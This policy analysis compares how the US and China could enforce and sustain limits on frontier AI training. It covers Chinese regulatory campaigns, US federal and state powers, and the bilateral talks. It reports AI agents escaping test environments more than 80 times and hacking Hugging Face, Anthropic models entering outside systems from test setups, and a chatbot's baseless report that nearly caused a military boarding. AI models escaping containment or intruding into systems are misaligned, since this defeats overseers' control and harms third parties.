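Chinese authorities often enforce rules in campaigns. They tolerate violations for years, then many agencies act at once, and after a while enforcement eases. A company that skips the filing process may therefore go unpunished for a long time.

The best-known campaign began on 3 November 2020, when regulators halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by Jack Ma's payments company, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. Ma had criticised China's financial regulators in a speech ten days earlier. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba, which Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). That July the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi within days of the company's listing in New York, and officials from seven agencies went into Didi's offices to investigate. The leadership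 began to ease the campaign in March 2022, after technology shares had collapsed. Vice-Premier Liu He told regulators to finish it as soon as possible, and Didi's app returned to the stores in January 2023.

The legal scholar Angela Zhang explains this cycle in *High Wire* (2024). In Zhang's account, China's leaders have great power but limited attention and poor information. While the leaders favour growth, agencies leave successful companies alone, and the companies take bigger risks. Eventually a scandal or an open challenge gets the leaders' attention. Once the leaders show displeasure, the same agencies compete to look tough, and they go too far because courts hardly restrain them. Officials are reluctant to report the damage, so the leaders change course only when it becomes obvious, for example in share prices.

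This explains why so many agencies were involved at Didi better than it explains the halt to Ant's share sale, which the Wall Street Journal reported was Xi's personal decision. Xi also wanted to reduce the power of private capital, so overeager agencies can't fully explain the campaign.

The CAC has since run smaller campaigns on AI. In April 2025, twenty months after the generative AI rules took effect, it began a three-month drive against AI misuse, starting with services that had never filed. Only 346 services had completed a filing by the end of March. The drive also targeted cloned voices, missing labels and tools for making fake nude images. By June, the CAC reported action against more than 3,500 AI products and the removal of about 960,000 pieces of content. These figures suggest that violations had been very common, although the CAC has a reason to make its campaigns look productive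 and the 3,500 products had broken various rules. The CAC's published list of targets did not include dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons.

If Beijing enforced a limit on training in the same way, companies would take it most seriously just after a summit or an accident.

### Why a province might protect a developer

Local governments carry out much of China's regulation, and they depend on some of the companies they regulate. A successful AI developer brings tax revenue, jobs and prestige, and officials who deliver growth improve their chances of promotion. The provincial internet offices that review AI services answer to provincial party leaders as well as to the CAC in Beijing.

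Local officials in China evidently enforced water pollution rules much more strictly where Beijing could see the results. Beijing judges these officials partly on readings from monitoring stations, which can detect only the pollution that enters a river upstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (2020), by Guojun He, Shaoda Wang and Bing Zhang, compared factories on either side of the stations. Factories just upstream emitted more than 57% less of a major pollutant than those just downstream.

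Cryptocurrency mining is a closer parallel to AI, because it also takes warehouses full of specialised chips. Xiao Yi, the party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, gave a mining company subsidies and electricity while national policy was turning against the industry. According to Chinese state media, the company used about a tenth of the city's electricity, and Xiao had officials falsify statistics to hide the mining. The central government caught him only after several years, and a court sentenced him to life in prison in 2023 for bribery and abuse of power.

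No similar case involving a frontier AI developer is publicly known. The leading developers may be too prominent for a province to hide, though a province could still help one hide a data centre.

### What American authorities can do to a company

Federal officials in the United States have much more access to frontier models than power over them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluate their advanced models. The Asia Society points out that these agreements are voluntary and that CAISI cannot block a release.

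The accord that six companies signed with Trump in September covers more of the development process. Besides audits, it calls for monitoring during training and oversight by a board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord has no penalties, but a company that advertises safeguards it doesn't have may be breaking ordinary consumer law against deceiving the public.

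California's frontier AI law sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, which is very little for the largest developers. The law works mainly through disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as relying on companies to design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims.

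The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in this approach. State officials said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Developers have to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and the break-in physically hurt nobody. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

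State attorneys general, the states' chief law officers, can sue AI companies without a law specifically about AI. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes how eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in their own state's courts, over the risks ChatGPT poses to children and other vulnerable people. The Florida Attorney General is also trying to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

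Private citizens can sue too. Survivors and relatives of victims of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University are suing OpenAI over its chatbot. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss their claims, arguing that they have no basis in established law (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If such suits succeed, they will give developers a financial reason to be careful. This incentive is weakest for the worst disasters, because no company could pay for the deaths of millions of people, and the survivors might have no working court to sue in.

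### California v. OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the break-in. The suit is based on two laws much older than the state's AI rules. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a whole community.

California Attorney General Bonta argues that OpenAI should have anticipated the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave deceptively, yet removed their safeguards and tested them in an environment they could escape. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it strictly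 controlled such testing.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, which notes that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Bonta also points to an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened security. OpenAI allegedly detected it within minutes, but the training run continued for two hours before human reviewers intervened.

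OpenAI has publicly replied that Bonta has singled it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It also says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic, for example, has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems from test environments. But this may not help OpenAI much against the claim that it misled people, because that claim depends on OpenAI's own statements.

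The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has revealed. Bonta says it answered his subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has been transparent.

The fines could be trivial. Bonta wants each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company, to pay $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the fines would total $400,000. They would be far larger if the judge instead counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

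An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, would matter more because it could dictate how OpenAI trains and tests its models. No court has ruled yet. Californian counties and cities won a major nuisance case over lead paint, but took 19 years to get from the first filing to a $305 million settlement. A judge can grant a temporary injunction much sooner if the state shows an urgent need for one.

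California's attorney general, Bonta, sued OpenAI even though the state has reasons to protect the company. Investment in AI, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta did not need the governor's permission to sue because California's voters elect the attorney general separately. Provincial regulators in China do not have this independence from local party leaders.

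### How fast, and how predictably?

American enforcement can be faster than Bonta's suit suggests. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. This was as abrupt as any action in China's technology crackdown. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a possible way around one model's safeguards.

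The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. It restricted access to the models, but a laboratory would struggle to develop a model that many of its researchers were not allowed to use. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos. The department's claim that giving someone access to a model counts as an export was new, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

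American enforcement is usually more predictable than Chinese enforcement, because companies can read the law, demand reasons and appeal. Export controls are an exception because their statute rules out the usual way of challenging an agency's decision in court, although a company could still argue that the agency had exceeded its powers. In China, the routine filing process is fairly predictable for a company that knows the tests, but enforcement campaigns are much harder to anticipate. Alibaba and Didi both publicly accepted their penalties instead of fighting them in court.

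Chinese officials can also investigate a company more closely than US officials can. The 2023 rules let them inspect a generative AI provider and make it explain its training data and algorithms. The officials who entered Didi's offices included police and state security. Bonta has to use subpoenas, which OpenAI's lawyers can contest. His office did still obtain the admission about 80 losses of control.

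### Military and intelligence projects

Neither the CAC nor a state attorney general can stop a military AI project. China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, a party body that Xi chairs, and civilian regulators have no authority over it. Xi could halt a project himself, but no independent court, legislature or newspaper could check whether the armed forces had obeyed.

An American president can halt a military project too, and Congress can cut off its funding. In 2003 Congress stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme to search personal data for signs of terrorism. It took journalists more than two years to discover that parts of it had continued under other names at the National Security Agency.

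American companies can also refuse to take part. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by putting it on a supply-chain blacklist, according to LBC. A Chinese company would find it harder to refuse, because the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

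### Could China halt a training run more easily?

Neither government is publicly known to have stopped a frontier training run, so the evidence comes from comparable cases. The halt to Ant's share sale shows that Xi can stop a huge private project in a day, without a new law or any court intervening.

An American president who ordered a company to stop training would have a weaker legal basis. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he needed authority from Congress. A president today could try export controls or emergency powers, and companies might comply before anyone tested the order in court. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have made a shutdown easier to carry out by requiring developers to be able to shut down their models promptly, but Governor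 Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is the closest thing to a test of a national halt. The government announced a crackdown in May 2021, and over the following weeks provinces ordered mines to close. China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from 44% in May to zero in July, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which uses miners' internet addresses to estimate their locations. By September the estimate had risen to 22%. The centre thought many miners had probably kept operating and hidden their locations until they felt safe.

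China's leaders could probably halt a company's known AI training run with less legal difficulty than an American president could. Making sure that no other run was under way would be harder. A frontier run is harder to hide than a bitcoin mine because it needs thousands of advanced chips and people with rare skills. But a secret military run would have the national government's help, which the bitcoin miners did not have.

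## Which officials and agencies could negotiate and run an agreement?

Presidents can promise to limit AI training, but other people would have to draft the limit and administer it for years. They would have to decide whether a new model is dangerous, answer the other government's questions, and order a company to change course when something goes wrong. In both countries, the people who can judge a frontier model and the officials who can give a company orders are mostly different people. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (Asia Society, 2026) calls this the expertise-authority gap.

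The Asia Society argues that until each government has a body with both, support from the two leaders will produce little more than a channel for talking. It accepts that mistrust and rivalry are more fundamental obstacles, but says a divided bureaucracy can waste the rare moments when leaders do want to cooperate.

### Five jobs, many owners

The Asia Society sorts the work into five functions. The table shows the main bodies that perform each one.

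| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); Energy Department laboratories, for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes |
| National-security review | National Security Agency (NSA); the White House cyber office | Ministries of state security and public security; the armed forces |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department; the White House science office | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency; the industry ministry |
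| Diplomacy | Treasury, for the current talks; State Department | Vice-Premier He Lifeng, for the current talks; Foreign Ministry |
| Political authorization | The president | Xi Jinping and the party's top leadership |

Suppose CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory agreed to run the same test, each on its own country's newest model, and found that both models could break out of an isolated computer. CAISI could warn the developer and its own superiors in the Commerce Department, but it couldn't block the model's release. The Shanghai laboratory could warn China's internet regulator, the CAC, which could stop the company from offering the model to the Chinese public but not from continuing to train it. To do more, either tester would have to persuade someone much more powerful, who might not know about the test.

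The Energy Department is a partial exception to the gap. Since April 2024, its nuclear weapons agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether they could help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. These testers work inside the national-security system and understand both the weapons and the models. The Asia Society thinks weapons of mass destruction may be the easiest subject for early technical talks, because neither government wants third parties to learn how to build them. Cyberattacks are a more sensitive subject, since Washington accuses Beijing of hacking American infrastructure. But cyber abilities are the only ones the June 2026 executive order directs American agencies to test for.

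### An agency and a network

CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, and its staff deal regularly with the leading American laboratories, but its political position is weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days in the job because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they put the new executive order into effect. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at the companies that build them, so the White House will have few qualified candidates if it rules out people with that background.

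China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions with no testing staff of its own. Several members test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025. Other members are university institutes and think tanks, some of them close to the industry ministry. The network has influential backers, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao, but they have no formal authority to negotiate for the government.

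This mismatch would cause trouble as soon as the two governments tried to name technical counterparts. CAISI's director could commit the agency to a joint set of tests if the Commerce Department approved. Nobody at CnAISDA could make the same commitment for the Chinese state, and no ministry would have to act on a member institution's findings. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on a US trade blacklist since 2025, which would make it an awkward partner for an American agency.

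CAISI would be awkward for Beijing too, because it assesses Chinese models for the US government. A Chinese researcher who explained a laboratory's weaknesses to CAISI could reasonably wonder who else would receive the information. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it, and officials in Washington, in turn, can easily take this as a request for American technology.

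The Asia Society hopes that official talks will push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few CnAISDA members and give them more power. That would help. Beijing could also set up an agency, but so far it doesn't appear to have done either.

### What went wrong after Geneva?

The first official US-Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel lapsed after the change of US president. The Asia Society says it lapsed mainly because generalists ran it. The State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led for the United States, together with the senior director for technology at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign-policy staff. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China. The American envoy's position disappeared when Donald Trump took office.

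China's Foreign Ministry represents China abroad, but it has little power over the domestic bodies that matter for AI. It can't instruct the NDRC, the CAC, the police or the armed forces, and it depends on outside scholars for advice on frontier models. If its diplomats promised that Chinese laboratories would report large training runs, they would have to persuade another agency to collect the reports. Foreign Minister Wang Yi sits on the Politburo, the party's leading group of about two dozen officials, and so personally outranks most ministers, but he is responsible for foreign affairs, not AI companies.

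The delegations, however, included more than the agencies that led them. According to Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the US sent the NSC, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent the Foreign Ministry, the CAC, the NDRC, the science and industry ministries and the party's central foreign affairs office. Most of the civilian agencies that could have carried out an agreement in China therefore attended.

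Few specialists in testing frontier models are likely to have attended. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI, was only a few months old, and CnAISDA did not yet exist. The list names only agencies, so a few technical staff may have been there. It also omits China's security ministries and armed forces, whose absence would have limited any discussion of cyberattacks or weapons.

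Better technical staff would probably not have rescued the meeting, because model evaluators could not have settled the complaints each side made afterwards. The United States complained about China's "misuse of AI", and China complained about American "restrictions and pressures", by which it probably meant limits on chip sales.

Later events suggest that political will mattered more. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, raised AI risks with Xi in August 2024, and that November the two presidents made their Lima promise on nuclear weapons without any new agency. The United States had already made the same commitment in 2022, so only Xi still had to agree. By April 2025, the new Trump administration had not said whether it wanted to continue the talks. The channel lapsed even though CAISI survived the change of president. After Trump and Xi decided in 2026 that they wanted to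 talk about AI, their officials were doing so within months.

The Asia Society is more convincing about what talks can achieve than about why they stop. The Lima promise required no tests of models and no information from companies. An agreement to give notice of training runs would require both, and even if both presidents were eager for one, they would still need someone to define a large run and check the runs each country reported. If CAISI had been working with a Chinese counterpart in 2024, Trump's officials would also have inherited a working relationship and would have had to decide to end it, whereas they could let the existing talks lapse by doing nothing.

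The current talks are a better test of the bureaucratic explanation, since both presidents say they support them. If officials fail to agree on definitions and staffing, that explanation will look stronger, though not conclusive. Chris McGuire, a former NSC official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that Trump feels free to permit talks because he is confident of America's lead. If Chan is right, Trump could lose interest when Chinese models catch up, even if CAISI and CnAISDA were working well together.

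### Who speaks for each side now?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the Super Intelligence Dialogue for the United States, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads it for China. They chaired the New York session on 20 September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. China's commerce ministry has since called that session the first AI dialogue and said it took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

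The Treasury is an unusual choice to handle AI safety talks, because it mainly deals with taxes, government debt, banks and sanctions. It got the job because Trump had already put Bessent in charge of the trade talks that led to the AI talks. Bessent also has a long-standing interest in AI, according to the Asia Society, but only a small staff to coordinate all the agencies that will want to take part. The Treasury's expertise is most relevant where an AI failure could damage banks or payment systems.

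Bessent's influence on AI policy goes well beyond the Treasury's usual business. The Treasury and the NSC directed and wrote the chip restrictions that the Commerce Department issued in November, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent had publicly differed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over those restrictions, but after the Shenzhen summit he said that everyone was committed to following the president's instructions. Bessent's own authority likewise comes from Trump's confidence in him, and a successor at the Treasury would not automatically have it. His role also means that he offers China cooperation on AI risks while helping to restrict its supply of chips.

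He Lifeng has more power at home than a Foreign Ministry negotiator would. He is a member of the Politburo, oversees finance and domestic commerce as well as trade talks with the United States, and has allies in the NDRC. But Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders:

- Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier, oversees science and technology policy.
- Zhang Guoqing, another vice-premier, oversees industry, including much of the country's computing infrastructure.
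- Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has a senior role in the party commission above the CAC.
- Xi himself chairs the commission that commands the armed forces.

Unlike Ding and Cai, He Lifeng does not sit on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party. He can negotiate tariffs largely within his own area of responsibility. A limit on AI training would also affect all the other officials' areas, and only Xi could make those officials carry it out.

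The link with trade gives the AI talks a regular schedule and two negotiators who know each other. It also exposes the talks to trade disputes, because they have no separate secretariat to keep them going if the trade consultations break down. On 4 December, He Lifeng was still recommending the trade mechanism as the way to manage differences when he met the American political analyst Ian Bremmer, according to 24 Chasa's *Хъ Лифън се срещна с президента на „Евразия Груп“ Иън Бремър*.

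Very little is public about the officials below Bessent and He. UDN reported in November that the next session would be on the 27th and that the two teams were still discussing the agenda and who would attend. No public account of that session seems to have appeared by early December.

Neither side had publicly named staff for the incident channel as of 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, and that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. The Asia Society draws on Triolo's work, so his view does not independently support its position.

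One dangerous mistake this year could have required a military channel. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), citing CNN, describes an American military intelligence analyst who used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst saw that the report was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it did not know about the incident. If the boarding had gone ahead, military commanders would have had the greatest need to talk, and a call from the Treasury to a vice-premier might have come too late. The crisis memorandum that the two militaries have agreed to conclude might cover such a case.

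Neither government has a clear lead body that can both assess frontier models and enforce limits on them. The nearest American candidate is the Super Intelligence Force, the interagency group behind the December deadline for hiring auditors, but its power comes from the president and its known work concerns American companies. The SAFE AI Act, which is not yet law, would do more to create such a body by giving CAISI binding powers. In China, the CAC, the NDRC and the commerce and science ministries each handle part of AI policy, and none has clear responsibility for frontier risk as a whole.

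### What can unofficial experts supply?

Scientists and former officials from the two countries have kept talking when their governments would not. Diplomats call talks between private citizens Track 2, and talks that also include serving officials Track 1.5. Camp and Bachman cite a count of eight such US-China dialogues on AI between 2022 and spring 2024, only two of which focused on frontier AI safety. Most participants came from foreign policy or the military, and few were engineers or worked for AI companies.

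Leading AI scientists take part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, have signed statements with Western colleagues. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. These red lines are much closer to the terms of a possible agreement than anything in the presidents' public statements. But the scientists did not have to say how an inspector would detect a violation inside a secret laboratory, or how either government would respond to one.

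Expert meetings can also produce a common vocabulary. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held talks on AI and national security for more than five years and have published a glossary of terms in instalments. Shared terms matter because the two governments have not even agreed on a name for the subject of their Dialogue.

Some Chinese participants in private meetings have good access to officials. Xue Lan, who leads Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, also chairs a national expert committee on the subject, and Fu Ying, the institute's honorary dean, is a former vice foreign minister. Ideas from these meetings can therefore reach the Chinese government quickly, but American participants may find it hard to tell whether a Chinese expert is offering a personal opinion or testing a government position. According to the Asia Society, American officials, including CAISI's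 staff, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings that both attended.

No unofficial group can commit a government, make a company hand over information or see classified test results. Camp and Bachman regard unofficial dialogues as preparation for official talks, and as a stopgap if official talks collapse. They also want more technical experts to take part, and they recommend a leading role for the American national laboratories. Both of them work at one of these laboratories, Sandia.

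The nuclear test ban talks of the early 1960s show both the influence and the limits of outside experts. In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, an unofficial forum on nuclear dangers, proposed placing sealed earthquake detectors in each other's countries to catch secret underground tests. Within months, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three of these "black boxes" on Soviet territory, along with two or three inspections a year. The United States wanted at least seven inspections. The scientists could not resolve that disagreement, and the treaty the two governments signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

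## Can either government make a promise that outlasts its current leader?

Donald Trump has to leave office in January 2029. Xi Jinping has no term limit, but he is 73 and has no publicly identified successor. A limit on frontier AI that lapsed when either man left would probably do little good, because the laboratories would still be operating and their models would be more capable. Each government therefore has to guess whether the other's next leader would keep the promise.

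A promise can last because too many people would have to agree to break it, or because someone would punish a leader who broke it. Most of the theory of credible commitment develops one of these two ideas.

### What could hold a leader to a promise?

George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy is harder to change when more veto players must consent and when their preferences are further apart. A veto player whose preferences lie between those of the others adds no further constraint, because it will accept any change they accept. Counting institutions can therefore mislead. A Senate full of the president's loyal supporters constrains the president very little, and China's seven-member Politburo Standing Committee constrains Xi very little if its members all want what he wants.

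When people or institutions can veto a government's decisions, its promises are harder to break but also harder to make in the first place. These vetoes protect an agreement only if the government needs consent to leave it as well as to join it, and the United States usually doesn't require that consent for leaving treaties.

The second idea is the audience cost, the domestic political damage a leader suffers for going back on a public commitment. In James Fearon's 1994 model, two governments are in a crisis, and each can attack, back down or escalate. The longer a leader escalates in public, the more political damage backing down will do. A leader who faces high audience costs will escalate only if willing to fight, so the rival can believe the threat. Fearon suggested that democratic leaders can show this willingness more easily, because voters can remove them from office.

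Michael Tomz later tested part of this with survey experiments. Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who stayed out from the start.

Fearon was writing about threats, whereas a promise to limit AI may have to outlast the leader who made it. Voters who dislike broken promises will punish a leader who breaks one, but a successor who campaigned against the agreement would be keeping a promise by leaving it. Trump's supporters, for example, wanted him to leave the Iran nuclear deal. Audience costs are therefore most useful while the original leader is in office, and may even work against an agreement afterwards.

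Foreign governments can also punish a leader who breaks an agreement. McGillivray and Smith (2000) argued that they often punish the leader rather than the country, by refusing to cooperate until someone new takes office. Leaders whom voters can easily replace therefore have a reason to keep their agreements, since voters can restore cooperation by electing someone else. But a president in a final term has little reason to fear this punishment.

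### Do democracies keep their promises better?

Charles Lipson makes the fullest argument that democracies keep their promises in *Reliable Partners* (2003). He argues that democracies debate policy in the open, so a partner can see early that a promise may be broken, that their leaders suffer politically for breaking promises, and that their constitutions let one government bind the next.

Much of the evidence comes from military alliances, because a war shows fairly clearly whether an ally kept its word. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) used data on what allies promised each other between 1816 and 1944, and found that they honoured their commitments about 75% of the time. Nondemocracies were more likely to violate their commitments, but so were major powers, and the United States and China are both major powers today. Violations were also more likely when a state's power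 or its way of making policy had changed since it signed.

Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, reached the opposite result. Earlier studies had noticed that democracies' alliances last longer, but a long alliance may never be tested. Gartzke and Gleditsch therefore looked at whether allies actually intervened, and found that democracies did so less reliably. They suggest this is because governments with different supporters take turns in power, and because organised interest groups can capture a policy that most voters don't follow closely. They also think democracies may choose formal alliances because their informal promises are weak.

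These two studies measured reliability differently. Many alliances require help only against a particular enemy or in a particular region, so an ally can stay out of a war without breaking its word. Leeds's method is better for judging whether states do what they promised, while Gartzke and Gleditsch's is closer to measuring whether help will come, which is what a worried partner wants to know.

Two later papers weaken the case for a large democratic advantage. In *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, Gibler and Nieman found democracies no more reliable than other allies, using a statistical model that also accounts for how states develop. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds argue that democratic leaders foresee the consequences of breaking promises and so make more limited ones. If so, democracies' good record comes partly from promising less, and an American government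 that took its own promises seriously might rather agree to exchange testing methods with China than agree to halt AI development.

*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) found that nondemocracies were more likely to abandon alliances when a new leader depended on different domestic supporters from the old one. Such changes had much less effect on democracies. Leeds and Mattes later examined leadership changes around the world from 1918 to 2018 and again found that democracies had more consistent foreign policies, according to Rice University's *New Rice book*.

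*Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes, 2023) makes this case for the presidencies of Obama, Trump and Biden. American policy towards China has been fairly steady since about 2018, but the two parties have agreed on competition, including limits on advanced chips. Consistency across foreign policy as a whole is also weak evidence that an agreement would last if one party opposed it from the start, and Mattes was speaking before Trump's second term.

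Cooperation may also be harder because the United States is a democracy and China is an autocracy. *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (Leeds, 1999) used game theory to predict that two democracies, or two autocracies, would cooperate more readily than one of each. Data on interactions between states during the Cold War fitted the prediction.

These alliances are very different from an AI agreement. An ally that fails to join a fight breaks its promise publicly, whereas a government that breaks a limit on AI training would try to do it secretly. Environmental agreements are also hard to check, and Kiesow Cortez notes that evidence that democracies comply better with them is much harder to find when researchers measure environmental outcomes.

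### Do Chinese leaders pay for backing down?

Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that some autocrats face audience costs too. These costs arise when party officials or generals can act together to punish a leader without first being arrested, and when foreigners can see that they might. Weeks sorted autocracies by who could remove the leader, then measured how often the target of a threat or show of force responded militarily in disputes since the Second World War. Targets were about as likely to resist one-party states as democracies, but more likely to resist personalist dictators, whose subordinates depend on them for jobs and safety.

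Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser challenged this kind of evidence in 2012. Many disputes in the standard data contain no explicit threat, and a target that doesn't use force may still have refused the demand. When they looked only at clear demands backed by threats, democracies had no advantage. That makes Weeks's comparison with democracies less informative, though the argument about who can punish an autocrat does not depend on that comparison.

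Jessica Chen Weiss found, partly through interviews with protesters and officials, that Chinese leaders can show resolve by allowing nationalist protests. These protests are dangerous for the party because a crowd that starts by denouncing a foreign country may turn on its own government. Allowing one therefore shows that leaders will take a risk, and makes it harder for them to back down. In May 1999, after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade, the authorities let students besiege the US embassy in Beijing. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, they kept students off the streets, and the American crew went home after 11 days. Weiss reads this restraint as a signal that Beijing wanted to settle the dispute.

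Chinese leaders would find it harder to use the public to support a limit on AI, because people protest over dead compatriots and disputed islands, not compute thresholds. Stopping a protest can show that leaders want a deal now, but it doesn't prevent them from abandoning it later. If the Chinese public saw a limit as an American attempt to keep China behind, nationalism would make it easier for leaders to break the limit.

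Xi's concentration of power weakens Weeks's argument as it applies to China. The country still has the institutions of a one-party state, but the people who could punish its leader now have good reason to fear him. In 2018 the legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency, and in 2022 Xi took a third term as party leader and filled the Politburo Standing Committee with allies. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, China's highest-ranking general, after Xi had removed most of the other officers on the Central Military Commission.

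The end of China's zero-Covid policy shows how little a public commitment may bind Xi Jinping. Xi had identified himself closely with the policy and defended it at the party congress in October 2022. After protests in late November, the government dropped most of it within about two weeks. The spread of the virus and the economic damage would have made the policy hard to sustain anyway, but no rival in the party visibly punished Xi for the reversal.

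Xi has already dealt with three American presidents, one of them twice. A leader who expects to stay in power can lose years of future cooperation by cheating, and will still be in office to take the blame. As long as Xi wants an agreement, few people in China could undermine it. The agreement will be at risk if he changes his mind or when he leaves power.

### How a president can commit the United States

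Trump could give a promise to Xi any of four legal forms.

| Form | Who has to agree at the start | Who can end it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate-approved treaty | President and two-thirds of the senators voting | In practice, the president, after the notice the treaty requires | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | President and a majority in each chamber | Disputed; Congress would have to repeal any law that carries it out | First US-Soviet limit on offensive missiles, 1972 |
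| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | President | President | Paris climate agreement, 2016 |
| Political understanding | President | President, without notice | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |

An executive agreement is any binding international agreement that a president makes without the two-thirds Senate vote, so both middle rows describe executive agreements. A political understanding is not legally binding. Everything Trump and Xi have announced on AI appears to be a political understanding.

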